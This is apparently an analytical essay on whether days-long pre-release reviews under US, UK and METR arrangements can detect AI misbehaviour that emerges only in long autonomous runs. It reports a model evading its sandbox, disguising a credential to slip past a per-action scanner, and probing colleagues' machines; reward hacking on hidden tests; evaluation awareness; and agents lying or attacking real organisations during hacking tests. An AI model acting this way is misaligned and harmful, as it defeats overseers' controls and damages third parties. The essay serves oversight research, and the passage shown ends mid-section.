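# Can time-limited pre-release reviews catch AI behaviour that appears only in long autonomous runs?

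## What would it mean for a review to catch a behaviour of long runs?

In a pre-release review, people from outside an AI company test a new model before the company makes it widely available. The reviewers may work for a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or for an independent research group. The review window, which is the calendar time they have, is usually days or weeks. After release, customers can leave the same model working by itself for hours, and some leave it for much longer. If the model misbehaves only late in such a run, reviewers may never see it.

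### Agents and runs

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent once someone connects it to tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight.

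The scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools, and it works as a loop. The model reads its instructions and writes a request, such as to open a file. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This continues until the agent finishes, stops to ask a question, reaches a time or cost limit, or a person interrupts it. A run is one continuous attempt, from the first instruction to the stop. Run length is the clock time the run lasts, and the run's trajectory is its whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results.

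Most runs are short. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that existing models could already handle more independence than users gave them. Run lengths can therefore grow after a review even if the model doesn't change, because people come to trust it with more.

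Those figures cover interactive sessions, with a person at hand. Agents have run for much longer when people set them up to do so. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent an empty project and told it to build a design tool; it ran for about 25 hours without interruption. Cursor, which sells programming tools, found that agents in a trial of its long-running mode commonly worked for more than a day. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the humans, by Anthropic's account, only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The same month, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its agent keeps working, and sets itself follow-up tasks, until someone puts it "to sleep".

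Cost still limits long runs. Fortune (2026), in an article about a swarm of agents that built a web browser for Cursor, described projects lasting days or weeks as expensive and also raised the risk of data leaks.

### Hours of what?

People give review windows, run lengths and task difficulty in hours or weeks, so the three are easy to confuse.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* supplies a good example. Epoch AI, a research group, built this benchmark with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Each task asks an agent to rebuild an entire program without access to the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours of human work, or roughly 6 to 49 times the run length. (The model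 may have met gotree's public code in training, which could flatter the result.)

The human figure is the kind used to calculate a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own running time. Since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, a model with a time horizon of two working weeks might seldom run for more than a day.

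A long run also doesn't require a hard task. An agent that watches a mailbox for a month may do only easy things. Other runs are long because there is a lot of work to do. A model worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention, so a reviewer with two weeks could not have completed that run even once.

Agent-hours are the combined running time of all runs. Suppose a reviewer has a review window of 30 days and starts 100 copies of the gotree task at once, each with a run length of 14 hours. The total is 1,400 agent-hours, all completed within the first day. Each run covers weeks of human work, but no agent has worked for longer than 14 hours, so a failure that needs 20 hours to develop has had no chance to appear. METR makes a similar point about difficulty when it refuses to count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

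Reviews also need calendar time for work other than running agents. METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and estimates that they could in theory finish in around a day. But the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs.

### Three ways to appear only in long runs

"It only shows up in long runs" can describe quite different behaviours, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let *h*(*t*) be the chance that a given misbehaviour appears during hour *t* of a run, given that it has not appeared earlier in that run. Its onset time is the hour in which it first appears.

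A behaviour may simply be rare, with a small and constant *h*(*t*). Long runs then show more of it only because they contain more hours. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per hour, a thousand one-hour runs should produce about one case, and so should ten hundred-hour runs. A reviewer can therefore get the necessary agent-hours from short runs in parallel.

Or the behaviour may become more likely as the run goes on, so that *h*(*t*) rises. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 in the first hour and 1 in 100 by the fiftieth, a thousand one-hour runs would almost certainly show nothing, and a reviewer who extrapolated from them would badly underestimate the danger. There is reason to expect some behaviours of this sort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and the instructions they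 forget may well include prohibitions. A test for this kind of behaviour has to compare late hours with early ones, so it needs long runs.

The remaining possibility is a threshold, where *h*(*t*) is zero until some event in the run makes the behaviour possible. Memory is the standard example. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, or fragments of words. The software engineer Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that no window now planned would hold a 24-hour run. When the window fills, the scaffold must drop or condense some of the text, and the agent can no longer use what is lost. Runs that end before this point cannot expose a failure that depends on the loss, however many are done, so a test must carry the agent past the threshold or start it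 beyond that point.

(Osmani also describes a steady decline in performance well before the window is full. So one cause, a filling memory, can produce a rising chance of error and then a threshold on top of it.)

A long run may reach a threshold within a few hours. Choi's 25-hour run used about 13 million tokens, or half a million an hour. If each token had taken up space in the context window once, a million-token window would have filled in about two hours. This assumption is crude because such totals can count the same text more than once, but it suggests that some "long-run" failures may appear in an ordinary test.

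Conversely, weeks of testing can miss a trigger that arises in real use. Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried out an agent for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, it deleted everything, despite an instruction to pause and ask her first. This is one person's account of one accident, and the two inboxes surely differed in many ways. Still, whatever set off the deletion had evidently not arisen in the test inbox, and another week of testing there might have added little.

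A single occurrence rarely shows which pattern is responsible. If an agent first disables a safeguard in hour 30, that might be a chance event that was equally likely in any hour, the result of a tendency that had been growing throughout the run, or a consequence of the agent's memory filling up in hour 29. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs several runs that go past hour 30 and a count of how often the behaviour appears at each stage.

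### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction. METR's time horizon measures capability, because METR adjusts the scaffold before the main test so that the model performs as well as it can. Misbehaviour in long runs depends largely on propensity. An agent that can delete a database is harmless in that respect if it never does so without permission, and a reviewer can infer little about whether it will from a better score on hard tasks.

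The science of propensities is younger than the science of capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly reported raw averages of a tendency, without a formal model like those that relate ability to difficulty. It proposes a model in which each task has a lower and an upper bound, because a tendency such as risk-taking can be too weak or too strong, whereas more ability always helps. This work does not yet give reviewers a standard figure for misconduct comparable to the time horizon.

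Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. This propensity can make the results of a capability test unreliable. A clear example is METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as described by the technology news site eWeek (2026). Sol sometimes used trial submissions to uncover hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code relevant to the answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Wording and scaffold can also change how often a model cheats, so the rate measured in a review may not hold in a customer's own set-up.

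Another issue is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. These scores measure capability. They show that models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not how often models consider the question unprompted.

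It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's signs of awareness, it sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar work in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse if it thinks it is in a simulation, because it expects no real consequences. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The experiments that alter a model's internal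 state seem the better guide, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model acts as people intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### What counts as catching

At a minimum, a review catches a behaviour when a reviewer observes it once, and for some behaviours that is enough. An agent that breaks out of its test environment a single time has shown that it can and sometimes will, and a developer might reasonably hold back the release on that evidence. But a reviewer still has to notice the behaviour in the record. METR has about 1,000 trajectories to check, so it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacks, and human reviewers then examine the flagged runs. A review could record misbehaviour that looks like ordinary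 work without anyone noticing it.

In a stricter sense, catching a behaviour means being able to estimate how often it occurs. If a reviewer finds one case in 1,000 agent-hours, the true rate could be several times higher or lower, and that difference matters enormously to a company about to start millions of runs. If the behaviour becomes more likely as a run goes on, a single average will mislead, so the reviewer has to estimate how often it occurs by a given hour and on a given sort of task.

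In the most demanding sense, catching a behaviour means understanding it well enough to fix it. People need to reproduce it, find what triggers it, change the model or its safeguards, and check that the change works in runs like the ones that failed. OpenAI did something like this in 2026 with a long-running model whose internal use it had paused, but it started from failures that its pre-release tests had missed. An outside reviewer who sees a failure the day before the review ends may only have time to report it.

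A reviewer can succeed at observing, measuring or explaining a behaviour and still fail at the others. The chances of success depend on whether the behaviour is rare, grows with the length of the run or appears only past a threshold. Can a reviewer who has a model for days or weeks do any of these for misbehaviour that appears only when the model works alone for a long time, and if not, what else could?

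## How long are the reviews, and what do they examine?

The United States government asks AI companies for up to 30 days with their most capable new models. President Trump set this limit in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026). Thirty days is enough time for a run as long as the 19-day attempt at a MirrorCode task. But the review is about hacking, and the order does not call for long runs or for tests of what a model does unprompted.

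### From benchmark to release

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a review focused on that kind of skill.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical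 infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order sets no date for public release, although WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the window as 30 days before public release.

Thirty days is also an upper limit, so a developer could comply by handing over a model for five days. The government has not listed what it must finish in that time. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens at the end. Her example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only to selected partners at the government's request. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its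 reasons.

Her rule would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. It would also treat an unfinished test as a pass, so reviewers could miss behaviour that appears late in a run. If a reviewer started a three-week run in the second week of a 30-day window, the model might be released before the run ended.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. According to legal commentary in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing or new statute. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the government's use of export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Claude Fable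 ten days after the order, and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

These positions are compatible, because the order creates no legal duty, but a company that had watched what happened to Anthropic still had good reason to cooperate. The actual length of a review therefore depends on bargaining. A developer could offer less than 30 days, and officials with other powers they could use could press for more.

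### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

The May draft, which appeared in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed the government access for up to 90 days, three times as long as the order Trump later signed. The licensing disclaimer was the same in both. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found only two notable differences: the signed order shortened the window and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

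David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and still an adviser, led the opposition. According to Gizmodo, he told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Only the second argument, about delay, bears much on whether the period should be 90 or 30 days; the other two are objections to having a scheme at all.

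AI companies warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for an industry that changes so fast, WIRED reports. Some wanted 14 days instead, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which relies on reporting by The Information and others.

OpenAI's launch dates may explain why 90 days seemed long. The company previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26 and introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 88 days later, on September 22. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6 that began on the day of the preview would still have been under way when its successors came out. Because reviews can overlap, OpenAI could still have released as many models, but each would have reached customers three months later. That delay is a disadvantage for a developer whose rivals might catch up in the meantime, especially rivals abroad and outside the scheme.

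The draft also had supporters, some of them in the industry. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly backed it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign and asked for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful.

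The voluntary 30-day review was a compromise. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing both terms, while others in the talks wanted the review to be mandatory. WIRED adds that Trump approved once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

The accounts in Axios, WIRED and Gizmodo mention competition, burden and government overreach, but they report no argument from either side about how long it takes to test a model. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 30 days as an estimate of how long a proper review takes. Five weeks after the signing, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, listed possible gaps in the scheme, including a review too short to identify risks, developers that decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few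 models.

A reviewer with 14 days could not complete a 19-day run. A reviewer with 30 days could complete many such runs in parallel, but would not have time to study the results, ask the developer for a change, and repeat the runs on the corrected model. A 90-day window would allow four successive rounds of 19 days, with two weeks to spare. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 therefore mainly removes the chance to check a repair, since a reviewer with enough computers could still observe nearly as many long runs.

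### The framework that the White House finished and kept

The order left the practical details to a framework that the agencies had to complete by August 1. A White House official said they met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies' role in drafting it is unclear. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the meeting that these firms had yet to see the details.

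Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models (those whose developers keep the model files private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review together, and no single office is in charge.

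One leaked detail that matters for long runs is that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, since an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. It also leaves less time to act on the results. If reviewers find a failure in a nearly finished model, the developer has to choose between delaying a planned launch and adding a safeguard in a hurry.

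The other is that the model must stay in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not use the model freely while the government had it. Such a rule has a safety rationale, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside has examined it. But a developer's staff are also the people most likely to give a new model days of real work, which is how OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model. A strict limit on staff access would cut off this evidence for a month, and the reviewers' own tests would have to make up for it.

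Several groups have tried to get the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In a letter dated September 9, AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The government's list of those records includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

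The government cited three exemptions for that document, including one that protects classified information. This is a little odd, because in August a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

The document is also only seven pages long and has to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners, which leaves little room to describe test procedures. Those procedures are presumably part of the benchmarking process, which the order makes classified from the start.

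De Mooy accepts that some of the technical material should stay secret, but she wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, for how long and with what outcome. She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. The government could usefully also publish the length of the longest run in each review. That would probably reveal little about the tests, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever left a model working for more than an hour.

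### Why more time would not be enough

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American tests as assessments of models' ability to attack computer systems. These are capability tests. The reviewers want to know whether a model can find a flaw, write code that exploits it and get into a protected network. They will try to bring out the model's best performance, because a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group would do the same.

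If the government spent a full 90 days on such tests, it would get a better estimate of the model's hacking skill. Some of the runs might be long, since breaking into a well-defended network can take many steps. But the tests would still measure how far the model gets when told to attack, not whether it begins to ignore an instruction after 20 hours of ordinary office work.

Many failures of the second kind involve no hacking skill. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox already had permission to use her email. A model could score zero on every hacking test and still behave like that. The NSA director might never designate such a model as covered under the order, in which case the 30-day provision would not apply to it.

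The Congressional Research Service places the order within a wider change in US policy. An earlier order by President Biden, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, dealt with AI safety, including whether AI systems act in line with human values. The 2026 order mainly deals with security. A memorandum that Trump signed three days later directs national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but the order sets no such standard for models used outside the government.

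The division between capability and propensity isn't strict in practice, because a capability test can expose a propensity that nobody set out to measure, as long as somebody examines the trajectories. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

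This is a reason for some optimism that the American review's staff might also discover misconduct by chance, but they can't rely on it. The UK institute noticed actions such as sending deceptive emails to strangers, which are conspicuous once they reach real people. If an agent quietly dropped a restriction during a long hacking exercise, it might just look good at hacking.

De Mooy identifies another limit, which is that the order applies to individual models, while companies increasingly deploy systems in which several agents share memory, call on one another and pass along permissions. She argues that an assessment should cover the whole system, including which tools and data the agents can reach and how one failure leads to the next. This matters particularly for long runs, because what an agent forgets after ten hours depends on how the scaffold software condenses its memory, and a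 customer may write that software months after the review. The government could therefore examine a model thoroughly for 30 days without ever testing it with the scaffold later used to run it unattended for a week.

### CAISI, the UK institute and METR

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also conducts reviews separate from the one under the order, through its own agreements with developers. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms.

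CAISI's remit is broader than hacking. In a statement carried by The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), it promised evaluations before deployment and "targeted research" to assess the capabilities of frontier models and improve AI security. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gave the government access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The 30-day provision doesn't include access after release. Under terms like those in the original agreements, CAISI could start a month-long run a week before release and finish it three weeks after. The result would come too late to prevent the launch, but it could still lead to a correction.

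It is unclear how these agreements fit with the review under the order. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so CAISI's staff may do much of the testing. Outsiders will find it harder to find out whether they do, because the administration reportedly told CAISI, within days of the order, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed.

The UK institute has typically tested models before public release, by arrangement with the companies. The White House interrupted this in September 2026, when its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all came out on September 22. A senior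 US official justified the request by saying that the companies are American and that the same policy applies to every new frontier model.

Under the request, the British review can start only after the US review ends. If the US review takes the full 30 days and the developer launches as soon as it ends, the British institute can test the model only after release. Unless the developer made special arrangements, the institute would have to test the public version, with all the filters in place that the institute was able to switch off in July. A developer could avoid this by delaying its launch, but it would lose sales.

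One argument for letting one government go first is that each additional reviewer is another place from which a dangerous model could leak. But two teams working at the same time would use different tests and might notice different things, without lengthening the review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is still unknown whether the American framework lets developers share models with foreign governments at all.

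WIRED reports that, with the order in place, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could begin to explore a similar framework with China. The European Union, whose AI Act singles out models partly by the computing used to train them, has instead adopted powers over models already on the market.

METR has no legal standing and works with whatever access a developer grants. It needs a week or two for an evaluation, but its access to the model may be shorter or longer than that. METR estimates that all the runs could finish in around a day, which implies that no single run can last much longer than a day.

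The table compares the four. "Unknown" does not imply that the reviewer keeps the figure secret.

| Reviewer | Calendar window | Subject of the tests | Longest test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Hacking ability, through a classified process | Unknown |
| CAISI | Before and after public release under the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; number of days unknown | Capabilities of frontier models, and AI security | Unknown |
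| UK AI Security Institute (July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | Unknown | Hacking ability, with internet access and some filters off | Unknown |
| METR (time-horizon evaluation) | Length of access unknown; the work takes at least one to two weeks | Ability on tasks of known human length, with checks for reward hacking | About a day, by inference |

Whether a limit of about a day leaves a serious gap depends on when misbehaviour tends to begin. A failure that usually starts in the third hour would show up in tests like METR's, but one that takes three days to emerge would not.

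## What has gone wrong in long runs, and how soon did it appear?

The best-documented failure that pre-deployment tests missed involved OpenAI's paused long-running model. In the only incident for which OpenAI gave a time, the model took about an hour to get around its restrictions, so short test runs may not explain why the tests missed the failure.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI built the model to work by itself for very long periods. By May 2026 it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company's usual tests did not reveal the problems that appeared later, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. It described the results on July 20.

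One incident happened during an internal OpenAI test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat app, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, should have blocked the submission, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the result.

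The leak did little harm, but nobody could undo it. Although OpenAI soon closed the submission, other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In the other incident, the model tried to cheat on a problem it had to solve. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to get them from the servers that ran the evaluation. When an automatic scanner blocked its access credential, the model disguised the credential and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the whole trajectory would have seen the problem, but the scanner checked actions one at a time, and each looked acceptable.

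OpenAI paused access after incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added trajectory-level monitoring, which checks where a sequence of actions is heading and can pause the session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before July 20.

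The replay is weak evidence. OpenAI gave no counts, so "considerably more" could mean half of the unwanted actions or nearly all of them. As OpenAI acknowledges, a replayed run may also go differently from the original, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well the second time, the safeguards have nothing to catch. The replayed tasks also came from failures that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, so success on them is a poor guide to how the safeguards would handle other kinds of failure.

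The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. Only a timeout kept it from doing damage. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

### Run length or persistence?

OpenAI suggests that evaluations designed for shorter-running models may miss such failures. But any review has time for an hour-long run, so run length alone can't explain why the tests missed this one.

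A better explanation is that the new model kept trying. Earlier models attempting the same contest failed to find a weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the submission. A test could expose this difference only if it put an obstacle between the model and its goal and contained a real weakness that the model could find. Such a test might have needed only an hour, and running a test without an obstacle for a hundred hours would not have revealed the difference.

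The hour is how long the model took to find the weakness, so it is not quite an onset time. OpenAI does not say how long the run had already lasted. By then the model had made a discovery about training, which may have taken many hours of experiments. A tester could skip those experiments by giving the model a finished result to post, but only a tester who had thought of this particular obstacle would do so.

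The length of the run may also have contributed, because OpenAI's models tended to lose instructions in long runs, and the order to post only on Slack could have been one of them. OpenAI does not say whether this happened or whether the model followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, which it could have done in the first minute.

Persistence and run length are also hard to separate, because a model that gives up at the first obstacle ends its own run, while a persistent model gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of finding a way out, a model that made 5 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time and one that made 100 would succeed about 87% of the time. The second model would look far more dangerous, even with the same chance per attempt. Judging by the published evidence, the older tests are more likely to have missed persistence than run length,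 and longer runs would have helped mainly by giving persistent models time to keep trying.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Emergence World, developed by the company Emergence AI, is one of the few published experiments in which agents ran for more than a few days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe it in *Emergence World* as a test of behaviour that shorter tests, lasting minutes or hours, cannot reveal.

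The researchers set up five copies of a small town, each with ten agents and the same starting roles, tools and laws, and ran them for 15 days of real time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all the agents in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth had a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries and long-term memories, and could propose new laws and vote on them. They lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn, receive as gifts or steal. The laws forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for the first three and could also lie.

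All ten Grok agents were dead within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. By the end of the first week, the towns' crime counts had clearly diverged, and the researchers considered the broad outcome in each town essentially fixed. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted, and all died partway through the experiment. On day 15, all ten Claude agents were alive and had committed no crimes. All ten Gemini agents were also alive, but were still committing crimes. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

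In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated in a nearly straight line for the whole 15 days. This fits a roughly constant chance of crime each hour, so a reviewer who watched for two or three days would have learned most of what there was to know about the crime rate. In the mixed town, the count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. But two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, so the curve would also have flattened if those two were among the seven agents that died.

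Akkil and colleagues report that small first-day differences in the agents' choice of tools and style of communication grew into quite different behaviour by the second week, so a one-day test might have been less informative. The experiment gives some support to reviews that last a week and some reason to doubt reviews whose longest run is a day.

The findings also depend on what the observer counts. The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, agents told others they had run out of credits when the town's ledger showed they still had some. A reviewer who tracked only the use of forbidden tools would have found no violations in this town.

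The set-up also encouraged some of the trouble. The instructions told agents that they could gain influence by asserting dominance physically, although they also said that violence was criminal, and one role description recommended "physical confrontations". *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules in such towns, notes that agents could report crimes but the reports had no effect, and no crime was punished. Every town shared these features, so they can't explain why the towns differed, but they make it risky to predict from the crime counts how the same models would behave during two weeks of office work.

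### Why one town per model is not enough

The results do not reliably rank the four models. Each town is a single observation, not ten independent trials, because its ten agents rob, help and persuade one another. If one agent burns down a building, the other nine are affected too.

Two of the four single-model towns died out. If the choice of model made no difference and each town had a 50% chance of dying out, exactly two of the four would die out 37.5% of the time, more often than any other number. The survival results alone could therefore be due to chance.

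To separate the effect of the model from chance, the researchers need to compare the differences between models with the differences between repeated runs of the same model. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times, and they say that the broad behaviour was consistent although the numbers varied. This is evidence that the model matters, but they give figures for only one representative run of each town. Counts of how the runs ended would make the evidence much stronger. For example, if they had run each single-model town three times and each model's three runs had ended the same way, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 256 under the 50% assumption.

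The same caution applies to their finding that agents' behaviour depends on which other agents they live with. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. More law-abiding neighbours might explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, or it might be an accident of how one town developed. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they used cheap versions of the models, so the companies' best models might have done better or worse.

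### Attacks during hacking tests

In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic says the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. For most of them, it reports when events happened by action number rather than by clock time.

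Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. By action 69 it planned to publish malicious software in a public code library for its practice target to install. It spent most of the run trying to get an account, and published the software at about action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

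Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target, a fictional company, for about 1,800 actions without success. At action 1,816 of 2,074, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same exercise were similar.

In the third incident, an internal research model worked on its exercise as intended until the practice machine it was targeting switched itself off after 24 hours. The model then searched more widely, wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

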